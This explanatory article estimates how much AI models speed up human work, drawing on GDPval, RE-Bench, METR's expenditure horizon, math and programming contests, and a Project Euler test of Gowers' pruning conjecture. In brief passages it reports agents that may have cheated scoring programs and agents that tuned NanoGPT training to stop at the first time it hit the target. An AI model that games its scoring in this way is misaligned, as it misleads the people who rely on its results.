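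Some contests convert failures into time. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest, as Ficek and colleagues explain, each wrong submission on a problem adds 20 minutes to a team's time if the team eventually solves that problem. Outside contests, even automatic checks need some human work. METR uses software to flag runs in which an agent may have cheated the scoring program, and several people then review those runs.

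### When a person has to check the answer

Most users don't have an automatic check. They have to read the answer themselves, and if it's wrong they may have to solve the problem without the AI. Let $c$ be the time it takes to check an answer and $H$ the time the person would need to do the task alone. The expected time is then:

$$\text{expected time} = a + c + (1-p)\,H$$

The user always pays for the attempt and the check, and pays for the human solution only when the AI fails. With a 10-minute attempt, 20 minutes of checking and a 120-minute human solution, the speed-up depends on $p$ as follows:

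| Chance that the AI is right | Attempt and check | Expected time redoing failures | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 90 minutes | 1.3x |
| 80% | 30 minutes | 24 minutes | 54 minutes | 2.2x |
| 95% | 30 minutes | 6 minutes | 36 minutes | 3.3x |
| 100% | 30 minutes | 0 minutes | 30 minutes | 4x |

Once failures and checking are counted, the AI's own speed matters little. At an 80% success rate, an AI that answers instantly would raise the speed-up from 2.2x to 2.7x. Halving the checking time would have the same effect, and raising the success rate to 95% would have a larger one. Even an AI that is instant and always right would reach only 6x if the user still spent 20 minutes checking.

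Below a success rate of 25%, using the AI wastes time on average, because the attempt and the check take 30 minutes and the expected saving is less than a quarter of 120 minutes. The same threshold applies to trying again after a failure, as long as the next attempt is as likely to work as the last. With unlimited retries, the expected time is $(a + c)/p$, which is 60 minutes at a 50% success rate, compared with 90 minutes for someone who tries once and takes over if the AI fails. At a 20% success rate, unlimited retries take 150 minutes on average, longer than doing the task by hand.

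The formula is too pessimistic in some cases. A failed answer may contain most of a solution, and fixing it could take much less than 120 minutes. The user can also do something else while the AI works, so the active human time at an 80% success rate is 44 minutes instead of 54. But the formula leaves out the time to write the request and assumes that the user notices every mistake.

Mistakes that the user misses make the AI look faster at first. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and the user catches only three quarters of its wrong answers. The user redoes 15% of the problems instead of 20%, so the expected time falls from 54 minutes to 48, and the speed-up rises from 2.2x to 2.5x. But 5% of the answers are now wrong without anyone knowing. If each of those later takes 10 hours to find and repair, that adds an average of 30 minutes per problem and the speed-up falls to 1.5x, while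 at 24 hours each there is no speed-up.

Someone who never checks gets the full 12x speedup at first. But if the AI has a 20% error rate and each error adds 10 hours, their average problem takes 130 minutes, slightly more than without the AI. The value of an AI therefore depends heavily on the consequences of a mistake. A METR researcher's note from January 2026 suggests that some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating, because reliability is critical and the work is hard to verify.

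The same note warns that a better AI may fail in more complicated ways, so each remaining failure takes more human work to fix. If the success rate rises from 80% to 90% but each failure takes 240 minutes to fix instead of 120, the improvement saves the user no time. The formula does not account for this because it uses the same $H$ at every success rate.

### OpenAI's estimates for professional tasks

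OpenAI used this kind of calculation in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which compared four of the company's models with professionals on 220 tasks. The experts who supplied the tasks estimated how long each would take a person, and reviewers checked the estimates, which averaged 404 minutes. Reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes on average, based on how long graders spent on a task the first time they saw it. The success rate is how often graders preferred the model's work to the expert's.

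The researchers calculated three speed-ups. The raw ratio is the expert's time divided by the model's. In the one-try version, an expert reviews the model's work once and redoes the whole task if it isn't good enough. In the repeated version, the expert keeps asking the model until it succeeds.

| Model | Success rate | Raw ratio | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
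| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

GPT-4o has the highest raw speed, answering in little more than a minute, but it saves the least time. Its work is good enough so rarely that an expert would be slower with it than without it. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes, and making it instantaneous would only raise its one-try speed-up from 1.12x to 1.14x. GPT-5's estimated cost advantage shrinks similarly, from 474 times cheaper than an expert by the raw ratio to 1.18 times cheaper after one try with review and rework, or 1.63 times with repeated tries.

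These adjusted figures are probably too low for GPT-5, because the calculation treats any work that loses to the expert's as useless. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate GPT-5's losing work, only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". In 23%, the experts thought GPT-5's version was better, and in most of the rest they described it as acceptable but weaker. If an expert redid only the bad and catastrophic work, the one-try speed-up would be about 2.2x. The graders' 109 minutes may also be too long for someone who wrote the request and already knows what they want.

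Other omissions favor the model. About 3% of the ratings of losing work were "catastrophic", a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud, but the estimates leave out the cost of such mistakes. The estimates also assume that the reviewer always recognizes bad work, although expert graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. However, the estimates also leave out the time that companies often spend reviewing human work, and this omission favors people.

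A later model had a much lower raw ratio. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.2 Thinking completed GDPval tasks more than 11 times as fast as experts, at less than 1% of the cost, and matched or beat them in 70.9% of comparisons. OpenAI based the speed and cost figures on what it calls historical metrics, and the figures don't include review or rework.

With the 2025 averages for human work and review, a model with these results would have a one-try speed-up of about 1.5x, compared with 1.12x for GPT-5. The raw ratio fell from 90x to about 11x, but the time an expert could expect to save went up. The comparison is rough because the 70.9% includes ties, while the 2025 paper counts only beating the expert as success.

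In newer results, Zeinali and colleagues estimate that GLM 5.2 saves an average of 1.64 hours (98 minutes) per GDPval task. They count no saving when the model's work is worse than the expert's, but they don't deduct any time for review. If each review took the 109 minutes that OpenAI measured, the entire saving would disappear. Zeinali and colleagues used an AI model to judge the work, and its verdicts agreed with those of human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons.

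The same data include recorded times for experts who used AI, counting time spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. They took about 23% less time than experts without AI, a speed-up of 1.3x. This falls within OpenAI's range of 1.12x to 1.39x, but the experts used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the agreement may be a coincidence. The experts with AI also seem to have produced better work, since GLM 5.2 matched or beat their work about half as often as it matched or beat the work of experts without AI. Some of the benefit may therefore have gone into quality instead of speed.

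All these figures describe a narrow set of jobs. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, point out that GDPval covers only 5% of US occupations.

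## How do time limits change the result?

The speed-ups so far compare how long a person and an AI take to finish a task, but many reasoning tasks have no definite end. Someone making a program run faster, for example, can always spend another hour and get a slightly better result. For such tasks, researchers usually set a time limit and compare the scores.

Suppose a task has a maximum score of 100. The AI improves quickly and then gets stuck at about 60, while the person starts slowly but keeps improving:

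| Time allowed | Person's score | AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 | 38 |
| 2 hours | 18 | 52 |
| 4 hours | 33 | 59 |
| 8 hours | 55 | 60 |
| 16 hours | 80 | 60 |
| 32 hours | 96 | 60 |

The time limit determines whether the AI or the person scores higher. The AI scores almost three times as high as the person with a 2-hour limit, but the person scores 1.6 times as high as the AI with a 32-hour limit. Their scores are equal at about nine hours.

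None of these score ratios is a speed-up. For that, we need to fix a score and compare how long each side takes to reach it:

| Target score | Person | AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63 minutes | 11 minutes | 5.8x |
| 50 | 6.9 hours | 1.8 hours | 3.9x |
| 59 | 8.9 hours | 4.1 hours | 2.2x |
| 70 | 12 hours | never | none |

The AI is faster at almost every score it can reach, but it scores lower than the person when the time limit is longer than nine hours. Score ratios also depend on where the scale starts. Adding 20 points to every score would reduce the ratio of the AI's score to the person's after two hours from 2.9 to 1.9, but it wouldn't change the times in the second table.

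### RE-Bench

METR found a crossing like this in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems it rates at eight hours. *RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, describes problems such as speeding up a kernel (a small program that runs on a graphics chip) and training GPT-2, an early language model, to answer questions. People and AIs started from the same solution, used a machine with one to six high-end graphics chips, and could check their score as they worked. The 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. They scored above zero in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat METR's own strong solution in 24%.

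The AIs were o1-preview from OpenAI and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

The 32-hour human result is the best from four experts who each worked for eight hours. Wijk and colleagues likewise took the best of several AI runs. Beyond eight hours, the human curve therefore shows how much it helps to ask more people. One expert working for 32 hours could have done better or worse.

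The agents produced and tested new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. Most of those solutions scored close to zero, so this isn't a 10x speed-up in the sense used here. But some were excellent, and on the kernel problem both models found better solutions than any of the nine experts who tried it.

Newer models probably no longer trail people at eight hours. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists how often each model passed these problems in METR's time-horizon runs. o1-preview passed 1% of the time, GPT-5 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 97%. If the pass mark is the one METR describes for its time horizon, Opus 4.6 almost always does at least as well as the average expert does in about eight hours.

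The pass rates don't show how quickly the model solves the problems, or whether four experts with a combined 32 hours would still outperform it. METR also made the problems and the agents' transcripts public, so some of the improvement may come from newer models having trained on them. Newer models don't always do better, since GPT-5.3-Codex passed only 25% of the time.

### Why an AI can lead early and then stall

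Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare a research problem to an apple tree. A person can reach every apple, while a robot picks faster but can only reach the lowest ones, which make up a share $\lambda$ of the total. If the person works for $x_H$ hours and the robot for $x_A$, and they find the apples within their reach at rates $r_H$ and $r_A$, the share still on the tree is:

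$$\underbrace{\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A}}_{\text{low apples}} + \underbrace{(1-\lambda)\, e^{-r_H x_H}}_{\text{high apples}}$$

Cunningham and Shetty measure effort in money, but the formula also works with hours. The scores in the first table come from this model, with $\lambda = 0.6$, $r_H = 0.1$ and $r_A = 1$. After $t$ hours alone, the person has $100(1-e^{-0.1t})$ points and the AI has $60(1-e^{-t})$. The AI finds low apples at ten times the person's rate but can never score more than 60 points.

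Under the model, running an AI for twice as long doesn't double the gain. In the example, the AI gains 52 points in the first two hours but only 7 in the next two, because it has already earned most of the points it can. If a person takes over for the second two hours instead, they add 9.

The fastest way to reach a high score is therefore to start with the AI and switch to the person once the person gains more points per hour. With these numbers, the switch comes after 2.6 hours. A person alone needs 23 hours to reach 90 points, while starting with the AI and then switching takes 17.5 hours in total, a speed-up of only 1.3x.

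Some recent results fit this account. Cunningham and Shetty describe an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a small language model's training code over two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they cut the training time by around 11%. Karpathy considered the improvements real but not groundbreaking. Cunningham and Shetty also quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that AI had helped to solve fifty-odd problems on a well-known list of open problems and that about six hundred were left. Tao expects a few more to fall with each big advance in the models, which in the apple picture means that each new robot is taller.

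The evidence that AIs find only shallow ideas is weaker than it looks. METR (2026) classified 77 improvements to the training code in the NanoGPT speedrun. Four were credited jointly to AI agents and a human partner, and none was a deep idea, but they weren't noticeably shallower than randomly chosen recent human improvements.

A flat curve may also reflect how people run the AI more than what it can achieve. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post on the joelbkr blog, METR staff recall that they expected the agents' scores on RE-Bench to level off quickly. A single run did level off, but the best score kept rising as they added more runs. Since agents can see their scores on most of these problems, a simple program could start one run after another and keep the best result. This wouldn't help an AI that gets stuck in the same place every time.

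The same post argues that many benchmarks give AIs too little time or money. On PaperBench, where the task is to replicate machine-learning papers, people scored about twice as high as the best AI but had four times as much time. On WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems, agents spend at most a few dollars on work that would cost hundreds of dollars if a person did it.

Sometimes the AI itself stops early. PostTrainBench allows ten hours for improving a language model, but several models quit after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tend to score higher. (That doesn't prove that the short runs would have improved with more time, since an agent may simply keep working longer when things are going well.)

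How long an AI keeps improving seems to depend partly on feedback. Ficek and colleagues gave two NVIDIA models five rounds to work on problems from the 2025 informatics olympiad. In each round, a model wrote up to 200 programs per problem, submitted ten and used their scores to guide the next round. The smaller model improved from 361 points to 468 and the larger one from 344 to 502, so the two AIs' curves crossed as well. On problems from a university contest that marks answers only right or wrong, both models stopped improving after two or three rounds. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a right-or-wrong result gives a model less useful information than a partial score.

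### Replacing hours with dollars

A time limit doesn't determine how much computing an AI can do, because it can run on one chip or a thousand. In July 2026 METR proposed the *expenditure horizon*, the amount of money at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person achieves more on larger ones. The AI's spending includes the cost of the chips it uses for experiments.

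METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. To estimate how much effort human progress took, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors. They recalled spending about 142 hours on six improvements that together saved 9.8% of the training time, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. The effort varied a lot, with one gain of 1.3% taking 5 hours and another of 0.3% taking 16.

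METR also had an AI model estimate, from the code, how many hours each improvement took. After scaling these estimates up to match what the contributors remembered, METR settled on about 16 hours per 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

Six AI models then started from the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 each to spend over five days. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their code. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster. GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster and had a horizon of $2,300.

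At METR's hourly rate, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work. An agent that spends $10,000 evenly over five days takes about 40 hours to spend $3,300. By this rough estimate, Opus 4.8 needed more hours than a person for the same improvement, though it could still have finished in fewer days because it doesn't stop at night. Cunningham and Shetty had loosely valued agents' contribution to such problems at a week of professional work in one place and a month in another, both well above 22 hours.

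The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks it probably underestimated the human effort, because it left out most of the background reading and discussion behind the ideas, so the true horizons may be longer. However, not all of the AI's improvements were worth having. Some worked only because the agent had tuned the training to stop as soon as it first reached the target. The speedrun's maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would accept changes that account for about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's.

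METR's runs may also have cost more than necessary. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, partly because each agent had constant access to 32 graphics chips. METR expects a better setup would cut the cost but doubts it would raise the final result much. Even the longest horizon is small compared with the roughly $250,000 METR estimates for all the human work on the speedrun.

METR acknowledges other limits to the measure. It works best when progress is steady, and it covers only AIs working alone, although a person with an AI might do better than either alone. Earlier AI work on the same problem makes the horizon shorter, and the March 2026 record already included some. Training an AI on the problem beforehand would also distort the result. If the AI's returns no longer fall faster than the person's, the curves never cross and the horizon doesn't exist. The Decoder's *METR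 introduces a new metric* adds that METR didn't test the newest models, such as Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

### Contests in mathematics

Contests are useful natural experiments because they have a fixed time limit, though the people and the AI often work under different conditions. Epoch AI, a research organization, held one in 2025 to measure how well people do on FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics questions. About forty strong students and specialists formed eight teams, and each team had 4.5 hours for 23 questions. They could use the internet and write code but not use AI. The teams solved 19% on average. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, or five questions, with one attempt at each. Together, the teams solved 35% of the questions, including all five that o4-mini got right.

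o4-mini didn't work to the same time limit as the eight teams. It took 5 to 20 minutes per question, so all 23 would have taken two to eight hours in a row, or up to 20 minutes at once. The teams put in about 180 hours of work for some 35 correct answers, or about five hours per correct answer. o4-mini took between 23 and 92 minutes per correct answer, which makes it roughly 3 to 13 times faster. This difference in speed is much bigger than the difference in accuracy, which was 22% for o4-mini and 19% for the teams.

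But this comparison may be unfair to people. Epoch AI thinks the human teams might have done substantially better with more time, and none of them had specialists in all four advanced subjects.

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, students get two sessions of 4.5 hours to solve six problems. According to Google's account, quoted by Willison, the company's 2024 systems solved four of the six after people had translated the problems into formal mathematical language. The systems took minutes to solve one problem and up to three days for the others. Three days is 48 times the average of 1.5 hours that a student has per problem.

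In 2025, Google and OpenAI both said their systems had solved five of the six problems within the students' time limit, without tools or internet access. Each successful answer therefore took at most 4.5 hours instead of up to three days, although the problems, the systems and possibly the hardware were different. Scientific American reports that only 26 of the 630 contestants did better than OpenAI's system.

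The olympiad certified Google's result, as Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) explains, while OpenAI didn't enter and had three former medalists grade its proofs. Google's model also had help that students don't get in the exam, including general hints and a collection of good solutions to other problems. It explored several solutions in parallel, according to heise online's *OpenAI and Google win gold at the Math Olympics*. So although the time limit was the same, we don't know how much computing the companies used within it.

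### Contests in programming

Teams of three at the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) have five hours to solve 12 problems on one shared computer. In 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) entered an AI that started ten minutes late and, by the company's account, solved eight problems within 45 minutes. It solved two more within three hours and none after that. The best human team finished with 11. If that team had solved fewer than eight after 45 minutes, as seems likely, it trailed the AI early and overtook it later, like the person in the example.

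OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems in a collegiate programming contest. OpenAI said the system had the same five hours as the human teams, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025), and an official contest judge evaluated its answers alongside theirs. The company also said, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition*, that the system's first answer was right on 11 problems and its ninth was right on the hardest. An OpenAI researcher told Willison (2025) that the models could run code but had no internet access. However, OpenAI used several models, and a human team sharing one keyboard can't work on problems in parallel to the same extent.

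AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, also holds finals in which nobody expects a perfect answer and the best score wins. In the 2025 final, an OpenAI model worked by itself for ten hours under the same rules as the people, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. It started well, lost the lead, regained it, and lost it again at the last moment to the programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) puts the winning margin at about 9.5%. The AI would have won if the contest had been slightly shorter. OpenAI sponsored the event and hasn't made public how much computing its entry used. The AI may again have done much more work in parallel than the people did in the same number of hours.

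AIs don't always do best early in a contest. In January 2026 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced that its agent, which used several companies' models at once, had beaten 804 people in a four-hour AtCoder contest the month before. According to CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026), the agent submitted nothing for the first two hours and then went straight into the lead. With a two-hour limit it would have scored zero. The model calls cost about $1,300. Across several contests, the agent's results corresponded to only 66th place among active users.

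At the 2026 AtCoder finals, the time limit no longer kept people ahead of AI. OpenAI again sponsored the event, and its system won both divisions. In the division with exact answers, it scored 8,300 points and the best person scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The system had no internet access but used extra computing power during the contest. An OpenAI researcher said that it usually solved every problem in earlier contests in under an hour. This time it needed about three hours for the fourth problem and longer for the fifth, after several failed attempts at both. These late solutions are hard to reconcile with the view that AI solves the easy problems quickly and then stops making progress, although it may just stop at harder problems now.

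An NVIDIA system also worked under the contestants' time limit when it unofficially beat the best contestant at the 2026 informatics olympiad. But if it worked like the general system that Ficek and colleagues describe, it could write up to 200 programs at once for each problem, while each contestant worked alone. The 2026 ICPC finals have not taken place yet; Zawya's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* gives the dates as 15–20 November.

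For the other AtCoder division in 2026, Psyho told Understanding AI that people would probably need at least a few more days to match the AI's score, but stressed that this is hard to predict (*An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026). If the contest lasted ten hours, as in 2025, and "a few more days" means three eight-hour working days, people would need 34 hours in total. The AI would then be at least 3.4 times faster than some of the best programmers in the world.

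## Does the speed-up grow or shrink as problems get harder?

An AI that is 12 times faster than an expert on a two-hour problem may have a larger or smaller advantage on a twenty-hour one, or may not solve it at all. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has conjectured that the advantage shrinks as problems get harder. A machine takes each step much faster than a person, but people are better at pruning, or ruling out whole approaches without trying them. The number of possible approaches grows quickly with the length of a solution, so pruning matters more on harder problems and should eventually outweigh speed.

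The idea is older than today's AI systems. In the abstract of a talk, *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?*, Gowers (2017) expected computers to overtake people at finding proofs within a few decades. He proposed studying how people narrow the search so that computers could learn to do it too. According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, Gowers has since given two reasons why AI may not learn this skill by itself. First, published proofs leave out the dead ends, so an AI trained on them sees few examples of a mathematician abandoning an approach. Second, a system fast enough to try everything gains little from learning what to skip.

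### From pruning to a formula

Holmes and Schmitt put the conjecture, which Gowers presented at a workshop in September 2025, into a form they could test:

$$t_{\text{machine}} = a \cdot t_{\text{human}}^{\,b}$$

Dividing the human time by the machine time gives the speed-up:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{t_{\text{human}}}{t_{\text{machine}}} = \frac{1}{a}\cdot t_{\text{human}}^{\,1-b}$$

If $b$ is 1, the speed-up is the same at every difficulty. If $b$ is above 1, the speed-up shrinks as problems get longer, which is what Gowers expects, and if $b$ is below 1, it grows. For example, a 12x speed-up on a problem that takes people two hours would become 3.8x on a twenty-hour problem if $b$ is 1.5, or 38x if $b$ is 0.5.

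A simple model of proof search shows where $b$ could come from. Suppose a proof is a string of $N$ symbols from an alphabet of $A$ symbols, so trying every string would take about $A^N$ checks. Pruning reduces this to $A^{pN}$, where a smaller $p$ means better pruning. The exponent $b$ is then the machine's $p$ divided by the person's.

For example, suppose the alphabet has 10 symbols and $p$ is 0.5 for the person and 0.75 for the machine, so $b$ is 1.5. For a proof of 8 symbols, the person checks 10,000 candidates and the machine checks a million. If the machine checks each candidate 1,000 times faster, it finishes in a tenth of the person's time. For a proof of 16 symbols, the person checks 100 million candidates and the machine checks a trillion, so the machine takes ten times as long as the person.

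### Fifty puzzles from Project Euler

Holmes and Schmitt tested the formula on 50 Project Euler puzzles published between May 2025 and April 2026. Their data came from MathArena, a project that runs AI models on recent mathematics problems, and covered 3,840 attempts by 26 configurations. A configuration is a model at a particular effort setting, sometimes run inside software that breaks the problem into parts and retries. They left out one configuration because MathArena had tried it only on seven problems that the plain models couldn't solve.

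The website records how long after publication each person submitted the right answer, so someone who starts a day late gets a time that is a day too long. To limit this error, the researchers took the geometric mean of the five fastest times for each problem. They measured the AI's effort in tokens per success, including the tokens used in failed attempts. Including the failures makes a large difference because the median failed attempt used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the median successful one. They also dropped any problem that a configuration solved in fewer than half of its attempts, since a single lucky success could otherwise determine the result.

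The exponent was below 1 for 20 of the 25 configurations, the opposite of what the conjecture predicts. These are the results for the four strongest models with the most data:

| Model | $b$ | 90% interval | Tokens for a problem ten times longer | Change in speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.467 | 0.36–0.60 | 2.9 times as many | 3.4 times higher |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 0.644 | 0.49–0.80 | 4.4 times as many | 2.3 times higher |
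| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.722 | 0.59–0.88 | 5.3 times as many | 1.9 times higher |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 0.813 | 0.61–1.03 | 6.5 times as many | 1.5 times higher |

When a problem takes people ten times longer, GPT-5.4 uses $10^{0.644}$, or 4.4, times as many tokens, so the ratio of human time to tokens rises by a factor of 10/4.4, or about 2.3. The fitted line gives about 32,000 tokens for a 24-minute problem and 143,000 for a four-hour one. If the model generated 100 tokens a second and did nothing else, it would need 5.4 minutes for the short problem and 24 for the long one, so its speed-up would rise from 4.4x to 10x. Individual problems can be far from the line, which explains only about 54% of the variation in the logarithm of GPT-5.4's token use.

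All five configurations with a $b$ above 1 ran inside software that retries problems or splits them up, but three others with similar software had a $b$ below 1. The intervals for four of the five include 1, and one of the five rests on only four problems. Such software could make a model search more, in a way that scales badly, but these results are weak evidence for that.

### Longer problems fail more often

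The same data show AI doing worse on long problems in another way. Holmes and Schmitt found that the chance of success falls roughly exponentially with human time:

$$p_{\text{success}} = 2^{-t_{\text{human}}/H}$$

Here $H$ is a half-life, meaning the AI has a 50% chance of solving a problem that takes people that long. GPT-5.4's half-life is 4.07 hours, so its predicted chance of success is about 50% on a four-hour problem, 25% on an eight-hour problem and 13% on a twelve-hour one. We would expect this pattern if each hour of work carried the same risk of a mistake the AI can't recover from.

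To test the curve, the researchers sorted the problems into six groups by human time and compared each group's average success rate with the prediction. The curve fit most configurations well, with a median $R^2$ of 0.92. $R^2$ was 0.994 for GPT-5.4 but only 0.47 for GPT-5.1. However, each $R^2$ is based on only six points at most, because the researchers had to leave out groups in which a model solved nothing. Only three or four of the 50 problems took people longer than the time horizons of the best models, so the predictions for eight or twelve hours are mostly extrapolation.

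An AI can take relatively little time on harder problems and still often fail to solve them, because the fit for $b$ uses only problems that the model solves in at least half of its attempts. GPT-5.4 passed this filter on 47 of its 50 problems, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, passed it on 6 of 28. The exponent therefore describes how solving time grows with difficulty only for problems that the model often solves.

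An example combines the two results. Suppose an attempt takes an AI 10 minutes on a one-hour problem and gets longer with an exponent of 0.644, while its chance of success follows GPT-5.4's half-life. The table gives the speed-up for a single attempt with failures ignored, for retries until the AI succeeds, and for one try after which the person takes over if it failed. (Checking takes no time here, since Project Euler does it automatically.)

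| Human time | Chance of success | Single attempt | Retry until success | One try, then the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | 6.0x | 5.1x | 3.1x |
| 2 hours | 71% | 7.7x | 5.5x | 2.4x |
| 4 hours | 51% | 9.8x | 5.0x | 1.7x |
| 8 hours | 26% | 13x | 3.2x | 1.2x |
| 16 hours | 7% | 16x | 1.1x | 1.0x |
| All five problems | | 13x | 1.6x | 1.2x |

As problems get longer, the speed-up grows if we ignore failures, grows and then shrinks if the AI retries, and shrinks from the start if the person takes over after one failure. A study that times only successful attempts could therefore report a growing speed-up even if the tool saves its users a smaller share of their time on longer problems.

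The speed-up with retries must eventually fall, because an exponential decline always outweighs a power of $t$. In the example, it peaks when the human time is $(1-b)H/\ln 2$, or about 2.1 hours. The true peak for GPT-5.4 is probably somewhat later, because its $b$ already includes the time spent on some failures, which the example then counts again. The peak should also come later for newer models, because the best 50% time horizon in the Project Euler data doubled about every 75 days between March 2025 and March 2026.

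The average speed-up over all problems depends mostly on how we count the ones the AI fails. The 16-hour problem makes up just over half of the human time in the example, so an AI that rarely solves it can't save much time overall, however fast it is on the other four. If the AI never solves it, retrying never ends, so the average speed-up with retries is zero.

### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

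The philosopher Toby Ord had already proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that success on METR's tasks declines exponentially as tasks get longer. If the risk of failure is constant for each minute a human would need, an AI's 80% time horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. GPT-5.4's horizons on Project Euler fit this well, at 1.35 and 4.28 hours. But on METR's more varied tasks, Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon is four to six times the 80% horizon, so success falls earlier and more gradually than a constant risk predicts.

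Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explains that Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, which we can write as

$$p_{\text{success}} = 2^{-(t_{\text{human}}/H)^{k}}$$

The exponential curve is the special case in which $k$ is 1. Hamilton estimated $k$ at about 0.6 for most AI models and 0.37 for people. With a $k$ of 0.6, the AI in the example would solve 74% of one-hour problems instead of 84%, but 21% of 16-hour problems instead of 7%. Its speed-up with retries on the 16-hour problem would be 3.3x instead of 1.1x. The speed-up would still peak, but on longer problems.

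*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a $k$ below 1 does not imply that an AI becomes less likely to fail the longer it works on a task. Suppose the AI has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 73% on one-hour tasks, 36% on eight-hour tasks and 25% on 16-hour tasks. The success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer because the AI already fails nearly all of the long tasks on which its half-life is one hour, even though its risk of failure stays constant within each task.

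Zhao points out that repeated runs of the same task can help separate these possibilities. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian, who found that 83% of sets of repeated runs in METR's data had the same outcome every time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Human time therefore leaves out much of what determines whether an AI can do a task. A 7% success rate on 16-hour problems could mean, as with GPT-5 on tasks near its time horizon, that the AI always solves a few of them and that retrying the rest is useless.

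### How robust is the exponent?

The filter is an obvious suspect for the low values of $b$. Among problems that take people a long time, it keeps those that happen to suit the AI, and the AI will tend to need fewer tokens for these. Holmes and Schmitt repeated the fit with a looser and a stricter filter:

| Model | Solved at least 25% of the time | At least 50% | At least 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
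| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 0.752 | 0.644 | 0.510 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.773 | 0.722 | 0.674 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.547 | 0.467 | 0.425 |

The exponent stays below 1 in every case, so the choice of 50% doesn't explain the result. But the exponent rises each time the filter is loosened to include harder problems. A tenfold increase in human time multiplies GPT-5.4's speed-up by 1.8 with the 25% filter and by 3.1 with the 75% filter. The filter can't be removed altogether, because the time per success is infinite for problems the model never solved.

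The researchers also varied the number of people in the human baseline. These are the results for GPT-5.4:

| Fastest solvers included | Typical human time | $b$ | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 minutes | 0.669 | 2.7 hours |
| 5 | 26 minutes | 0.644 | 4.3 hours |
| 20 | 63 minutes | 0.558 | 18 hours |
| 50 | 3.3 hours | 0.472 | 107 hours |

Using the fastest 50 people instead of the single fastest person doesn't change the direction of the result, but it makes the typical human time, and so every speed-up calculated from it, about 12 times larger. Much of that increase probably comes from people who began a problem hours or days late.

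Random errors in the human times could also make $b$ too low, because the fitting method treats those times as exact and errors in them flatten the line. If all the scatter around GPT-5.4's line came from such errors, the true exponent would be $b/R^2$, or 0.644/0.541 = 1.19, and Gowers would be right. That is unlikely. Averaging five solvers' times instead of using one solver's should remove much of the random error and raise $b$, but GPT-5.4's exponent fell slightly, and those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rose by only about 0.02. Averaging would not remove errors that all five solvers share, for example if a problem came out while most of them were asleep.

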